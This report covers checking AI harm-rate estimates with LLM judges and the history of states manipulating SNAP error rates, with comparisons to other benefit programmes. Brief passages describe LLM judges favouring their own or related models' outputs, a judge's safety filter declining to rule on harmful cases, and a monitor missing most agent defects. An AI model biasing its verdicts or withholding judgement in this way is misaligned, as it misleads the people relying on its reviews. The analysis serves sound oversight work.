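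In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a second parent rejudged AI replies to 30 prompts involving risks to children. The parents agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.525. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged 100 counselling dialogues without seeing a language model's verdicts. The model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39.

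Judging how serious a harm was can be even harder. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research read reports of 10 incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

The two studies of clinicians both used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two reviewers, but got very different results. Bentley and colleagues got 0.77, and Jafari and colleagues 0.147. In Jafari's study, suicide and self-harm were among the topics with the most disagreement, and ADHD had the least.

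The review forms probably explain part of the difference. Bentley's clinicians answered 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Jafari's psychiatrists scored broad qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm, from 1 to 5. They had detailed descriptions of each score and 90 minutes of training, so a rubric alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

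The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Jafari's psychiatrists typically differed from their average rating by only about half a point, and alpha can be low when most replies get similar scores. Bentley's clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared habits that outside clinicians don't. Even so, they disagreed about a quarter of the time, and in 27.5% of those disagreements one clinician chose the best rating and another chose the most harmful.

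### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Even a careful verifier makes mistakes. Suppose 0.05% of conversations are harmful, and the verifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will flag 450 of the 500 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate.

A verifier can correct its own rate with the formula that Pinterest uses for its language model. Statisticians call it the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, after the authors of a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives it in two steps. The measured rate is made up of the harmful cases caught and the harmless cases wrongly flagged:

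measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

As before, r is the share of harmful cases caught (the *sensitivity*) and f is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. Many papers use the *specificity*, 1 − f, instead of f. Solving for the true rate gives Pinterest's formula, (measured rate − f)/(r − f). In the example, this gives (0.145% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%), or 0.05%.

The corrected rate is again sensitive to errors in the estimate of f. Suppose the verifier estimates f from 10,000 conversations known to be harmless. The verifier should wrongly flag about 10 of them, but could easily flag 6 or 14. The corrected rate would be 0.094% with 6 wrong flags and 0.006% with 14.

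An error in r matters much less. If the verifier thought it caught 80% of harmful cases instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.056%. The difference follows from the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Applied to harm rates, the formula multiplies the uncertainty about wrong flags by the squared harmless share, which is nearly 1, and the uncertainty about misses by the squared harmful share, which here is one in four million.

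The same correction can work well when the thing being counted is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The classifier correctly recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times to get an interval, varying both the papers and the classifier's accuracy. But the classifier wrongly flagged three of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, an error rate of 3.2%, which is 64 times the harm rate in the example above.

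A perfect score on a small test can also mislead, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does not treat sensitivity as a known 100% when the reviewer missed nothing in the test cases. It recommends the correction only when there are many test cases and they are representative of the cases being measured.

A reviewer's accuracy may also depend on which AI model's outputs are being reviewed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored language models' marking of exam answers by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect marking. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers and 0.09 when marking another's. Assuming the judge was equally accurate on both could make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. The same could happen when reviewing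 for harm, so a verifier whose accuracy was measured on an old model's replies would need to measure it again for a new one.

Dividing the flagged rate by the share of defects the reviewer catches doesn't correct for misses if the reviewer flags nothing, because the result is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one case it reported no defects. A near-zero rate from such a reviewer is therefore very weak evidence about the true rate.

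### How well language models judge harm

On some tasks, language models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In Bentley's study, GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating. But the four models tested caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the majority rated most harmful, so a verifier using one of them could miss about a fifth of the worst cases.

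Accuracy also varies with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were poor at judging advice in regulated areas such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence.

False alarms can be a serious problem too. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of AI models that process audio, compared a language model's verdicts with human ones on 500 replies. The language model missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 13.7%. With the same false alarm rate in traffic where 0.05% of replies are harmful, the measured harm rate would be nearly 14%. Ordinary traffic should trigger fewer false alarms, but the test didn't measure how many fewer.

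All 43 were refusals that also explained the danger or suggested an alternative. OpenAI's grader made similar mistakes with the Claude models. Training a model to refuse more helpfully could therefore raise its measured harm rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives even worse results. One automated judge had flagged all 6,642 replies in the study, but people considered only 22% of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. These cases were unusually hard because they came from attempts to elicit harm and had all triggered the first judge. The researchers didn't label replies that the first judge had passed, so the study can't show how many harmful replies that judge missed.

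A model used as a judge sometimes returns no verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, one model's safety filter stopped it from judging many cases, and these were disproportionately the harmful ones. Dropping these cases would make the measured rate of harm too low, so a person should judge them instead.

### Shared bias and drift

A judge can favour the model it is judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

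*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that showed no one's writing style. They didn't favour their own selections when the author was hidden, but they gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own, even when the label was false. One explanation for both results is that labels cause some bias, which blinding would prevent, and real text causes more, which blinding would not prevent. A model judging its own text may prefer the style or share the misconceptions behind it.

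The bias can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family, although one small Llama model gave itself lower scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can fail to separate bias from real differences in quality. Most of this research concerns scores and rankings, so it's unclear how much the bias would affect verdicts on harm.

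Shared bias is particularly damaging in a re-review. Suppose a developer's grader misses 100 harmful replies, and the verifier uses a related model that misses 90 of them. Even if the verifier re-reviewed every case, it would find only 10 of the 100 mistakes, and the high agreement would make the developer's rate look reliable.

A verifier can reduce the risk by choosing judge models from other developers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) did this when testing replies to users with signs of psychosis. Some risk remains because models from different companies can still make similar mistakes.

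A judge's standards can also change over time. One judge in *UDHRBench* missed 20 violations for every compliant reply it wrongly flagged. After the researchers added examples to its instructions, the ratio fell to about 5 to 1. A similar edit between two quarterly reports could change the measured rate even if the traffic stayed the same. Companies also update or withdraw their models without notice.

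The same version of a model can also give different answers when it repeats a test. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, and the share of consistent answers ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. Human reviewers can also drift, so Bentley and colleagues checked their clinicians' agreement after every 30 conversations. It fell from 0.81 to 0.77, which could easily be chance. A verifier could detect both kinds of change by including the same already-decided cases in each round of reviews.

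### Should a model do the re-review?

The best argument for automated re-review is scale. Confirming a very low rate can require reading about 200,000 conversations, which a model could do. Fewer strangers would also see users' private messages.

The argument against using a model for the second review is that reviewing more cases doesn't correct the model's bias. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will do so in a sample of any size, and a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. People still have to judge cases to estimate the model's error rates.

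Combining model and human review seems better than using either alone. Suppose a model with the accuracy in the earlier example reads 200,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of those and about 200 harmless ones. People can then read all of the roughly 290 flagged conversations and remove the false alarms, which is far more reliable than subtracting an estimated number of false alarms.

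That leaves the 10 harmful conversations that the model missed. If people read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and found no harm, the model could still have missed up to about 200. Planting known harmful conversations can give a tighter estimate. If the model caught 90 of 100 planted ones, its sensitivity would be roughly 82% to 95%, so the 90 harmful conversations that people confirmed in the sample would imply a total of about 95 to 110.

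The true total could be much higher than this estimate if the real misses involve a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant. The random sample of unflagged conversations is therefore still worth reading, because it could reveal a common kind of harm that both the model and the people who wrote the planted cases missed.

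## What happens when the reporting body gains from a low rate?

For years, states could win cash bonuses for low error rates in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and owe penalties for high ones. From 2004 to 2015, USDA awarded more than $220 million in bonuses and assessed almost $27 million in penalties. The national error rate kept falling even as the programme grew, and reached a record low of 3.2% in fiscal 2013.

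Some of the fall came from a rule change in January 2012, when USDA raised the tolerance from $25 to $50 and many small errors stopped counting. But states were also reducing the recorded size of errors after their own reviewers had found them.

For its September 2015 audit, *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, the USDA Office of Inspector General (OIG) visited California, Connecticut, Florida, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Vermont and Wisconsin. It found that in all eight states, private consultants or committees of state staff worked to reduce or remove errors before the state reported them to the federal government.

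### How states made errors disappear

The consultants taught reviewers to keep investigating when they found an error, but not when they found none. One consultant said managers should commend reviewers "for each review finding that confirms a correct case".

Reviewers often looked for expenses that the household had never reported. One reviewer found that a household earned more than it had told the caseworker, then helped the recipient identify prescription costs that would offset the extra income. Federal policy forbids this. Reviewers also collected more payslips than usual, hoping that a longer average would bring the household's income closer to the caseworker's figure. In one case this cut an error from $91 to $74.

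States also misused their *error review committees*, which are supposed to study errors to prevent future ones. Seven of the eight states had such a committee, or something similar, review individual cases before reporting them. In one case, a reviewer found an overpayment of $164. A consultant on the committee suggested averaging child support over a longer period than normal and asking the recipient about childcare costs, and the error fell to $84.

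Small changes like these added up. One state's reviewers lowered its reported rate from 3.86% to 3.45%. A committee in one state lowered a rate from 3.45% to 2.91% by reducing or removing errors in 16 of the 53 cases it examined. This was probably the same state, since the 3.45% figures match. If so, it cut its reported error rate by about a quarter in total.

The auditors also compared states' error rates before and after they hired a consultant.

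| State | Fiscal year of hiring | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 2004 | 8.77% | 4.94% |
| Nebraska | 2005 | 5.60% | 4.45% |
| Florida | 2007 | 8.59% | 4.15% |
| Wisconsin | 2009 | 7.38% | 1.11% |
| Texas | 2010 | 6.90% | 2.13% |
| Maryland | 2012 | 6.06% | 3.40% |
| Vermont | 2014 | 9.66% | 2.58% (not yet official) |

The average fall was 55%, and four of the seven states received bonuses totaling more than $15 million soon afterwards. California isn't in the table because only some of its counties hired a consultant.

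Quality control workers in three states opposed the consultants' methods, but officials in two states said they had to hire a consultant to keep up with other states. One SNAP director called the bias "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

### Why the correction didn't work

The regression estimator can correct a state's rate only if the verifier sees evidence that the state hasn't shaped.

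Suppose that this time the state reviewer spots the payslip and finds that the mother of two received $500 when her correct benefit was $420. Before reporting the $80 overpayment, the reviewer phones her and learns of a childcare bill she never mentioned. Counting the bill raises her correct benefit to $450 and reduces the error to $50, which counts as zero because it is below the $58 tolerance. The federal reviewer sees a genuine bill and a correct calculation in the file, and agrees.

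The same thing can happen across a whole sample. Suppose a state reviews 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain an error (counting cases rather than dollars for simplicity). The state's reviewers find 80 of the errors and miss 20 by accident. USDA rechecks 400 of the cases, including 32 with errors the state found and 8 with errors it missed.

If the state reports honestly, X and x are both 8%. Federal reviewers find all 40 errors in their subsample, so y is 10%. The corrected rate is also 10%, the true rate.

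Now suppose the state reworks half of the 80 errors before reporting and reports only 40. Federal reviewers see 16 reported errors in their subsample and find the 8 that the state missed, but they accept the 16 reworked cases as correct. X and x are both 4% and y is 6%, so the official rate is 6%, which corrects for the errors the state missed by accident but not for those it deliberately reworked.

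Dropping cases lowers the rate almost as much. If the state instead classifies those 40 cases as incomplete, 60 errors remain among 960 completed cases, a rate of 6.25%. The adjustment for incomplete cases adds less than 0.1 percentage points. USDA may catch improper drops, because federal reviewers also look at dropped cases.

Like one-sided appeals, extra scrutiny of only the error cases can bias the state's own rate even if every change is right.

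An AI developer could also lower its reported rate by having staff reread only the conversations that its grader flagged and overturn some of the verdicts. Locking the verdicts before the verifier draws a sample wouldn't help if staff had already changed them. But a developer can't easily add evidence to a transcript, so changed verdicts are easier to find if the verifier reads the original conversations.

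### What the federal reviewers missed

In fiscal 2011, federal reviewers disagreed with the states on only 129 of 20,022 cases, or about 0.6%. That could have meant the state reviews were excellent. To check, the auditors re-examined a random 60 of the 3,167 rechecked cases from the eight states.

None of the 60 had received a full, independent federal review, and the auditors judged 27 of the re-reviews deficient, some for more than one reason. In 17 cases, the file lacked the documents needed to support the state's finding. In 8, federal reviewers had left conflicting information unresolved, and in 10 they had accepted a wrong finding. One state had recorded a recipient's income as $1,751 a month, although its own paperwork showed that her uncle gave her another $350 to $500. Correcting this could have added $222 to the error.

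Supervisors in three regional offices said deadlines could prevent in-depth reviews. One added that regional managers expected staff to accept the state's finding unless the file already proved it wrong. USDA's head office knew the re-reviews were weak. Its own checks in fiscal 2012 and 2013 found that regional staff had wrongly approved between 21% and 60% of the cases examined, depending on the region. The head office sent letters and suggested training, but didn't require formal corrective action.

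The auditors also criticised the federal review handbook, which applied to every state. It allowed reviewers to assume that a household's circumstances hadn't changed if they found no evidence to the contrary. Reviewers could use this shortcut, called "likely conclusion", for 43 of the 48 items they had to check. In one case a reviewer used it for most items without interviewing the recipient or obtaining any documents.

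The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP for USDA, refused to abolish the shortcut. It argued that reviewers would have to drop more cases, and that states could then use dropped cases to hide errors. That is a real risk, but assuming that nothing has changed can hide errors too. Reporting the rate with and without the cases that rely on this assumption would at least show how much it affects the rate.

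### How strong was the evidence?

The Food and Nutrition Service complained that the audit drew broad conclusions from 80 of 8,936 cases and 60 of 3,167. The first figure should be 80 of 5,769, because the auditors drew that sample from the cases that only the states had reviewed. More importantly, the precision of a random sample depends much more on its size than on its share of the population. If 27 of 60 random re-reviews are deficient, the true share in those eight states is probably between 32% and 58%.

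The auditors replied that random selection made their sample representative. But elsewhere in the audit they stated that they made no projections, partly because the sample was too small to meet their own precision standards. They also hadn't chosen the eight states at random, so the 45% can't be used as a national estimate.

The agency had a stronger objection to the before-and-after comparison, which was that training, better computer systems and data matching could also have reduced errors. The auditors answered that they had found no evidence that these caused the sudden falls, which generally came only after a state hired a consultant. Their answer isn't conclusive, because a state might hire a consultant and retrain its caseworkers after the same bad year, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one anyway. The reworked cases are better evidence of manipulation, because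 the auditors could see errors being reduced in ways that broke federal policy.

The agency also noted that only two of the eight states had supplied documents describing how their committees handled errors. But by then it had begun its own investigation, which later found that the problem was much more widespread.

### Two years without a national rate

The agency's reviewers visited all 53 state agencies (a count that includes some territories) between April 2015 and September 2016. The Food and Nutrition Service later reported that the reviewers had found data integrity problems in 42 of them. More than half had misused error review committees, and more than half had failed to give federal reviewers complete case information.

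USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, an internal briefing from about May 2016, lists what reviewers had found in the first 21 states. Seventeen had tried to reduce errors before reporting them, and only Idaho was operating without bias. Managers in Virginia and Montana had directed staff to break federal rules, and Alaska had destroyed records.

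At that point, officials planned to assign rates to the states with biased data. They expected a national rate of 4% to 7% for fiscal 2015, compared with 3.66% the year before. In the end, USDA published no state or national rates for fiscal 2015 or 2016 because it couldn't rely on the states' data.

The national rate was 7.36% by fiscal 2019, about twice the 2014 rate. More honest reviews probably explain part of the rise, but nobody can say how much, because the true rate in the earlier years is unknown. This makes comparisons over long periods unreliable. The true increase was probably smaller than the one Reason cites as evidence that errors have soared, from 3.2% in 2013 to 10.62% in fiscal 2025.

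The Department of Justice also pursued states under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained with false information. Eight states settled between 2017 and 2021, including Alaska, which the department alleged had wrongly received bonuses four years in a row. Julie Osnes, a consultant whose advice featured in the cases, and her company paid $751,571, according to the department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*.

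The government had recovered $41 million by June 2020, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020). Two later agreements, which the department announced in *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million* and *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*, brought the total to about $65 million. These deals settled allegations, so no court decided whether the states had broken the law.

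Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. It also required states to open their computer systems to federal reviewers and told USDA to evaluate the integrity of at least two states' reviews each year.

The Food and Nutrition Service proposed in 2023 to count unverifiable cases as errors and also to separate quality control staff from the managers responsible for caseworkers' decisions. Its investigation had found managers pressing reviewers to conclude that the caseworker was right. It also wanted reviewers to check the state's most recent decision on a household instead of a random month's benefit. That would have been simpler and given reviewers fewer chances to pick a convenient period for averaging income.

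The agency withdrew the whole proposal in January 2025. The Food and Nutrition Service explained only that it had decided to consider additional provisions.

A more radical option was to stop states from doing the first review. A National Academy panel had recommended this in 1987, and the 2015 auditors asked the agency to study it again. The agency cited a 1989 study in which the Urban Institute, a research organisation, found little evidence that federal reviews would be better and estimated that they would cost the federal government 16% more. The auditors noted that this study came before states started using consultants. The extra 16% could be worth paying if it prevented the kind of manipulation the auditors found.

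### When does honest reporting pay?

Decades earlier, Congress's auditors had concluded that penalties based on error rates gave states an incentive to find fewer errors in AFDC, the former cash welfare programme (GAO, 1980). Officials in several states agreed, and one said that reviewers might become less vigilant.

Penalties could also influence what counted as an error. From 1975, AFDC reviewers ignored errors caused by recent changes in a family's circumstances. An official told GAO that the government had introduced this grace period partly because states feared penalties. A study that GAO cited estimated that the grace period reduced reported payment errors by 16% in 15 states.

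GAO wanted Congress to drop the penalties. The federal department that ran AFDC disagreed, arguing that the threat of penalties had helped lower error rates. GAO accepted that the threat had worked in the past, but thought states now had enough reason to improve because they paid for about half of the benefits. That argument was weaker for SNAP in 2015, when the federal government paid for all the benefits.

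Penalizing high rates doesn't have to lead to dishonest reports if the penalty for misreporting is large enough. A simple model of this is the *inspection game*, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and the other decides how carefully to check.

Suppose hiding one error lowers a state's rate enough to save it $10,000. USDA rechecks 40% of the state's cases, but a recheck exposes a hidden error only 10% of the time because reviewers mostly rely on the state's file. The regression estimator scales up what they find to all the state's cases, so on average it cancels 10% of the state's gain and leaves $9,000. The chance that USDA rechecks this case and exposes the error is 40% × 10%, or 4%. The state therefore gains on average from hiding the error unless the fine for misreporting exceeds $9,000/0.04, or $225,000.

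| Share of cases rechecked | Chance that a recheck exposes the error | State's average gain before any fine | Fine needed to deter hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | $9,000 | $225,000 |
| 80% | 10% | $9,000 | $112,500 |
| 40% | 50% | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 90% | $1,000 | $2,800 |

Doubling the number of rechecks halves the necessary fine. Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 90%, perhaps by giving reviewers direct access to payroll records, reduces the fine by a factor of about 80. Without a fine, the reporting body gains by hiding in every row of the table, because on average the correction can only restore the rate that honest reporting would have produced.

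A larger penalty for high error rates makes hiding errors more attractive. If each hidden error saved the state $100,000 instead of $10,000, every fine in the table would have to be ten times larger.

USDA couldn't fairly fine a state for every discrepancy, though. If honest reviewers missed errors in 2% of cases, a recheck of 400 cases would find about 8. At $225,000 each, the state would owe $1.8 million for ordinary mistakes. A fair fine requires evidence of intent, such as reviewers requesting extra payslips only after finding an error. Such evidence is hard to get, so a dishonest state is less likely to pay, and the fine has to be even larger to deter it.

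The settlements were a penalty of this kind. Wisconsin received a bonus of $1.9 million after hiring a consultant and later agreed to pay $7.0 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*. If a state could gain $1.9 million by misreporting and had to pay $7.0 million if caught, misreporting would be profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught was below about 27%. If repeated bonuses made the gain larger, misreporting could be profitable even with a higher chance of being caught.

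The verifier can also gain from reviewing less thoroughly. Suppose a thorough re-review costs $1,000 more than a quick one, and exposing a hidden error is worth $20,000 to the verifier. The extra work pays only if it exposes a hidden error in at least one case in 20. If states became honest, the verifier would save money by returning to quick reviews, and hiding errors would become profitable again. A verifier can avoid this cycle by committing in advance to a fixed number of thorough reviews. SNAP's rules already fixed the number of re-reviews, but regional staff short of time had made them less thorough.

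### Higher stakes from 2027

The cost-sharing that starts in October 2027 makes a low error rate far more valuable than the old bonuses did. A state that issues $3.7 billion of benefits a year would save $185 million by lowering its error rate from 10.1% to 9.9%, because its share of the cost would fall from 15% to 10%. In a sample of 1,020 cases with average benefits of $337, the state could achieve this by hiding five errors of $150 each, saving about $37 million per hidden error, if federal reviewers missed them all.

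States will also have more reason to prevent real errors, because they will pay part of each overpayment. A state that pays 10% of benefits loses $10 on a $100 overpayment, but that loss is tiny compared with what the state can save by moving into a lower band.

So far, critics have mostly worried about access to benefits. In *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities says some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get help. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) objects that the system penalizes states for payment errors but no longer rewards them for ensuring access, and notes that Arizona's caseload halved between January 2025 and February 2026.

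The cost-sharing may not be the main cause of such falls in caseloads. Corinth (2026) reports in *Paying for Payment Errors* that national caseloads fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, even as unemployment rose slightly. But the law that created the cost-sharing also extended SNAP's work requirements, and that extension would reduce caseloads on its own.

None of these critics alleges that states have resumed reworking errors. One warning sign would be an unusual number of states with official rates just below 6%, 8% or 10%. Honest improvements are unlikely to produce that pattern, because a typical standard error of 1.1 points makes it almost impossible to aim just under a threshold. But with only 53 state agencies, distinguishing such a pattern from chance could take several years of data.

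## How do other benefit programmes divide the work?

In SNAP, states could rework errors because they did the first review themselves. Other benefit programmes give the first review to outsiders, or leave it with the states but check the states differently.

| Programme | Who draws the sample | Who reviews first | Who checks the reviewer | Effect of that check on the rate | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
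| SNAP | State | State | USDA re-reviews a subsample | Corrects it | Penalties and, from October 2027, a share of benefit costs |
| US cash welfare (AFDC) and Medicaid in the 1980s | State | State | Federal agency re-reviewed a subsample | Corrected it | Loss of federal money |
| Medicaid today | Federal contractor | Federal contractor | State can dispute findings | A successful dispute changes it | Corrective plan and, from October 2029, repayments |
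| US unemployment insurance | State | State | Labor Department monitors the work | None directly | Warnings beside the rate and a corrective plan |
| UK Housing Benefit | Auditor | Auditor | Central government reads the auditor's report | None directly | Council can lose subsidy |

### Medicaid uses outside reviewers

Medicaid's Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) has always used outside reviewers to check payments. But until 2019, states themselves reported how often they had enrolled people who didn't qualify, according to KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program* (2026).

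The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid, transferred those eligibility reviews to a contractor. It did so because many states had struggled to meet deadlines and had interpreted the instructions differently, according to its *Changes to the Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control and Payment Error Rate Measurement* (2017). CMS refused to let any state keep the work, though it didn't accuse them of hiding errors.

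Contractors now review 17 states a year (counting the District of Columbia as a state), so each state is reviewed every three years. To check whether the patient behind a payment qualified for Medicaid, the reviewer looks in the state's computer systems for proof of income and other evidence, but doesn't contact the patient. If the proof is missing, the state has to find it, or the payment counts as an error. The state sees the finding before it becomes final and can dispute it.

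The latest national rate, estimated from 47,807 sampled claims, is 6.12% of federal payments, or $37.4 billion. The 95% interval is 5.73% to 6.51% (CMS's *2025 Medicaid & CHIP Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2026)).

About 77% of that money went on payments with missing documents or skipped administrative steps, and many of those payments may have been correct. CMS could identify a definite loss in only $8.3 billion, or about 1.4% of payments. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that its improper payment rate, like USDA's, doesn't measure fraud.

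The rate also gives little information about a large part of the programme. Medicaid pays private health plans a fixed monthly sum for each member, and these payments made up $375 billion of the $611 billion total. CMS found an error rate of 0.00% in these payments, apart from errors in members' eligibility. But reviewers check only what the state paid the plan, not what the plan paid doctors and hospitals.

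CMS tested eligibility decisions, people and payments as sampling frames. It chose payments because the law requires a rate of improper payments. As a result, people who use a lot of care are more likely to enter the sample, and PERM no longer has a separate sample of people whom states turned away. Several commenters objected. CMS left wrongful denials to the reviews that states carry out in the two years between PERM audits.

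### Did outside review reveal hidden errors?

In the group of 17 states that includes California, the eligibility error rate was 2.3% in 2014, when states did the reviews, and 22.32% in 2020, when a contractor did them. This difference does not necessarily mean that the states had been missing or hiding nine errors in ten.

However, the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, changed the eligibility rules between the two measurements. KFF attributes the rise in the national rate after 2019 to the new standardised audits, but says most of the eligibility errors involved missing documents or administrative mistakes. The pandemic also interrupted the 2020 review, and CMS warns that the results may not be comparable with others.

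By 2023 the same states' rate had fallen to 3.90%, even though a contractor still did the reviews. Pandemic rules had suspended eligibility renewals, so reviewers did not count errors such as late renewals. A change in what counts as an error can therefore shift the rate by about as much as it had risen earlier, and the figures can't show how much of that rise came from using outside reviewers.

From October 2029, a state whose Medicaid eligibility error rate exceeds 3% must repay the federal money above that threshold, and missing documents will count toward the rate. Twelve states exceeded 3% in their latest audits. But CMS cautions that it is "impossible to accurately compare" rates between states, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026).

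The state samples are also small, with 97 to 644 eligibility reviews each. CMS has aimed for state rates accurate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If an eligibility rate had that margin, a state whose true rate was 2% would have a measured rate above 3% about one time in four. Whether such a state would have to pay depends on how CMS allows for sampling error.

### Unemployment insurance trusts the states' findings

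In unemployment insurance, states draw and review the sample themselves, through a check called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), the ten smallest states sample 360 payments a year and the others sample 480. Every state also samples 450 denials, split equally among people with too little past work, people who left a job for a disqualifying reason, and people rejected on other grounds.

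The state's investigators contact claimants and employers, even when checking a denial (U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*). So they can find facts missing from the file, which a Medicaid contractor would probably miss.

States overpaid 12.65% and underpaid 0.50% of the $36.0 billion in benefits they issued in the year to June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. The overpayment rate leaves out payments that were "technically proper" under state law. Some states, for example, formally warn claimants who haven't looked for work rather than counting the payment as an error, so two states could make the same payments and report different rates.

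Federal staff monitor sample sizes, deadlines and the quality of investigations. They also compare the benefits in each state's sampling frame with the total that the state reports separately. If the gap is too large, the published rate carries a warning that the sample didn't cover all benefits. This comparison is a simple way to test for coverage error without reopening any cases.

The U.S. Department of Labor calculates the overpayment rate from cases that state supervisors have closed, and doesn't apply a regression estimator. If investigators missed a fifth of overpayments, the true rate would be about 15.8% instead of 12.65%. Monitoring might improve next year's investigations, but this year's published rate would still be too low.

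The Department also warns about unfinished cases instead of raising the error rate to account for them. Its example report, for a state called ZZ, gives an overpayment rate of 11.6%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, and notes that 15.9% of cases were unfinished. SNAP's formula would add about 0.6 points to the overpayment rate.

This lighter approach may suit unemployment insurance better than it would SNAP. States fund most regular unemployment benefits by taxing their own employers, so they have a reason to find overpayments. A poor result also leads to a corrective plan rather than a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars.

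### UK auditors extrapolate from a council's cases

In the UK, local councils pay Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent, and claim most of the cost back from central government. An auditor tests a sample of each council's cases. If the auditor finds a mistake, they check other cases for the same mistake and extrapolate the result to the council's whole claim.

Suppose the tested cases cover £200,000 of benefit and contain £1,000 of overpayments. If the council has claimed £20 million, the estimated error is £100,000. The Department for Work and Pensions then decides whether to take back any of the subsidy.

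This estimates the cost of a particular mistake, which an overall error rate doesn't do, and it saves work because the auditor runs follow-up tests only after finding a problem. But the first sample can easily miss a problem. If a mistake affects 3% of cases, a random sample of 20 has a 54% chance of containing none, and the auditor would have no reason to look further. A council with one bad case in its first sample also faces more tests than an equally careless council whose sample happened to contain none.

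### Why the older US penalties failed

AFDC and Medicaid once had two-stage systems much like SNAP's. In 1973 the federal government announced it would withhold money from states if more than 3% of their AFDC payments went to ineligible families, or if overpayments to eligible ones exceeded 5%. Maryland sued, and in 1976 a court rejected those limits as arbitrary but agreed that the government could set reasonable ones (GAO, *Issues and Alternatives for Reforming Quality Control Systems*, 1986).

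In 1979 a congressional committee directed that states reduce their error rates to 4% in both programmes by September 1982. By 1984, error rates in AFDC, Medicaid and food stamps had fallen to nearly half their original levels. The threat of penalties may have caused the drop, but the states did most of the measuring and had a reason to find fewer errors. The government expected penalties in the three programmes to total about $2.5 billion for 1981 to 1988.

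In 1985 the federal government issued 31 penalties in AFDC and Medicaid, and all were later cancelled. Congress cancelled the 22 in AFDC. A 1988 appeals ruling on how to value certain errors eliminated five of the nine in Medicaid, and the HHS Departmental Appeals Board cancelled the last four in 1992.

The board still accepted valid sampling as evidence, and had earlier found it very likely to be at least as accurate as reviewing every case. But it held that the estimates had to be precise enough to show that a state had missed its target.

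Alaska's estimated rate was 7.86%, above its target of 4.00%, but allowing for sampling error, its actual rate could have been as low as 1.64%. The other three states could also have met their targets once sampling error is considered. In 2017, CMS described the dispute as being about a 3% threshold, but the targets in these cases ranged from 4.00% to 6.54%.

The board was most troubled that the agency had set no minimum precision for the estimates. A state with a very uncertain estimate could lose money just as easily as one with a precise estimate, although the law required equal treatment. The board also pointed out that errors in the estimates wouldn't cancel out over time, because a state paid when its estimate was too high but got nothing back when it was too low.

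SNAP's new cost-sharing also relies on point estimates, but the 1992 decision probably won't help states challenge it. The board was interpreting a different law, and Congress has now written the SNAP bands into statute.

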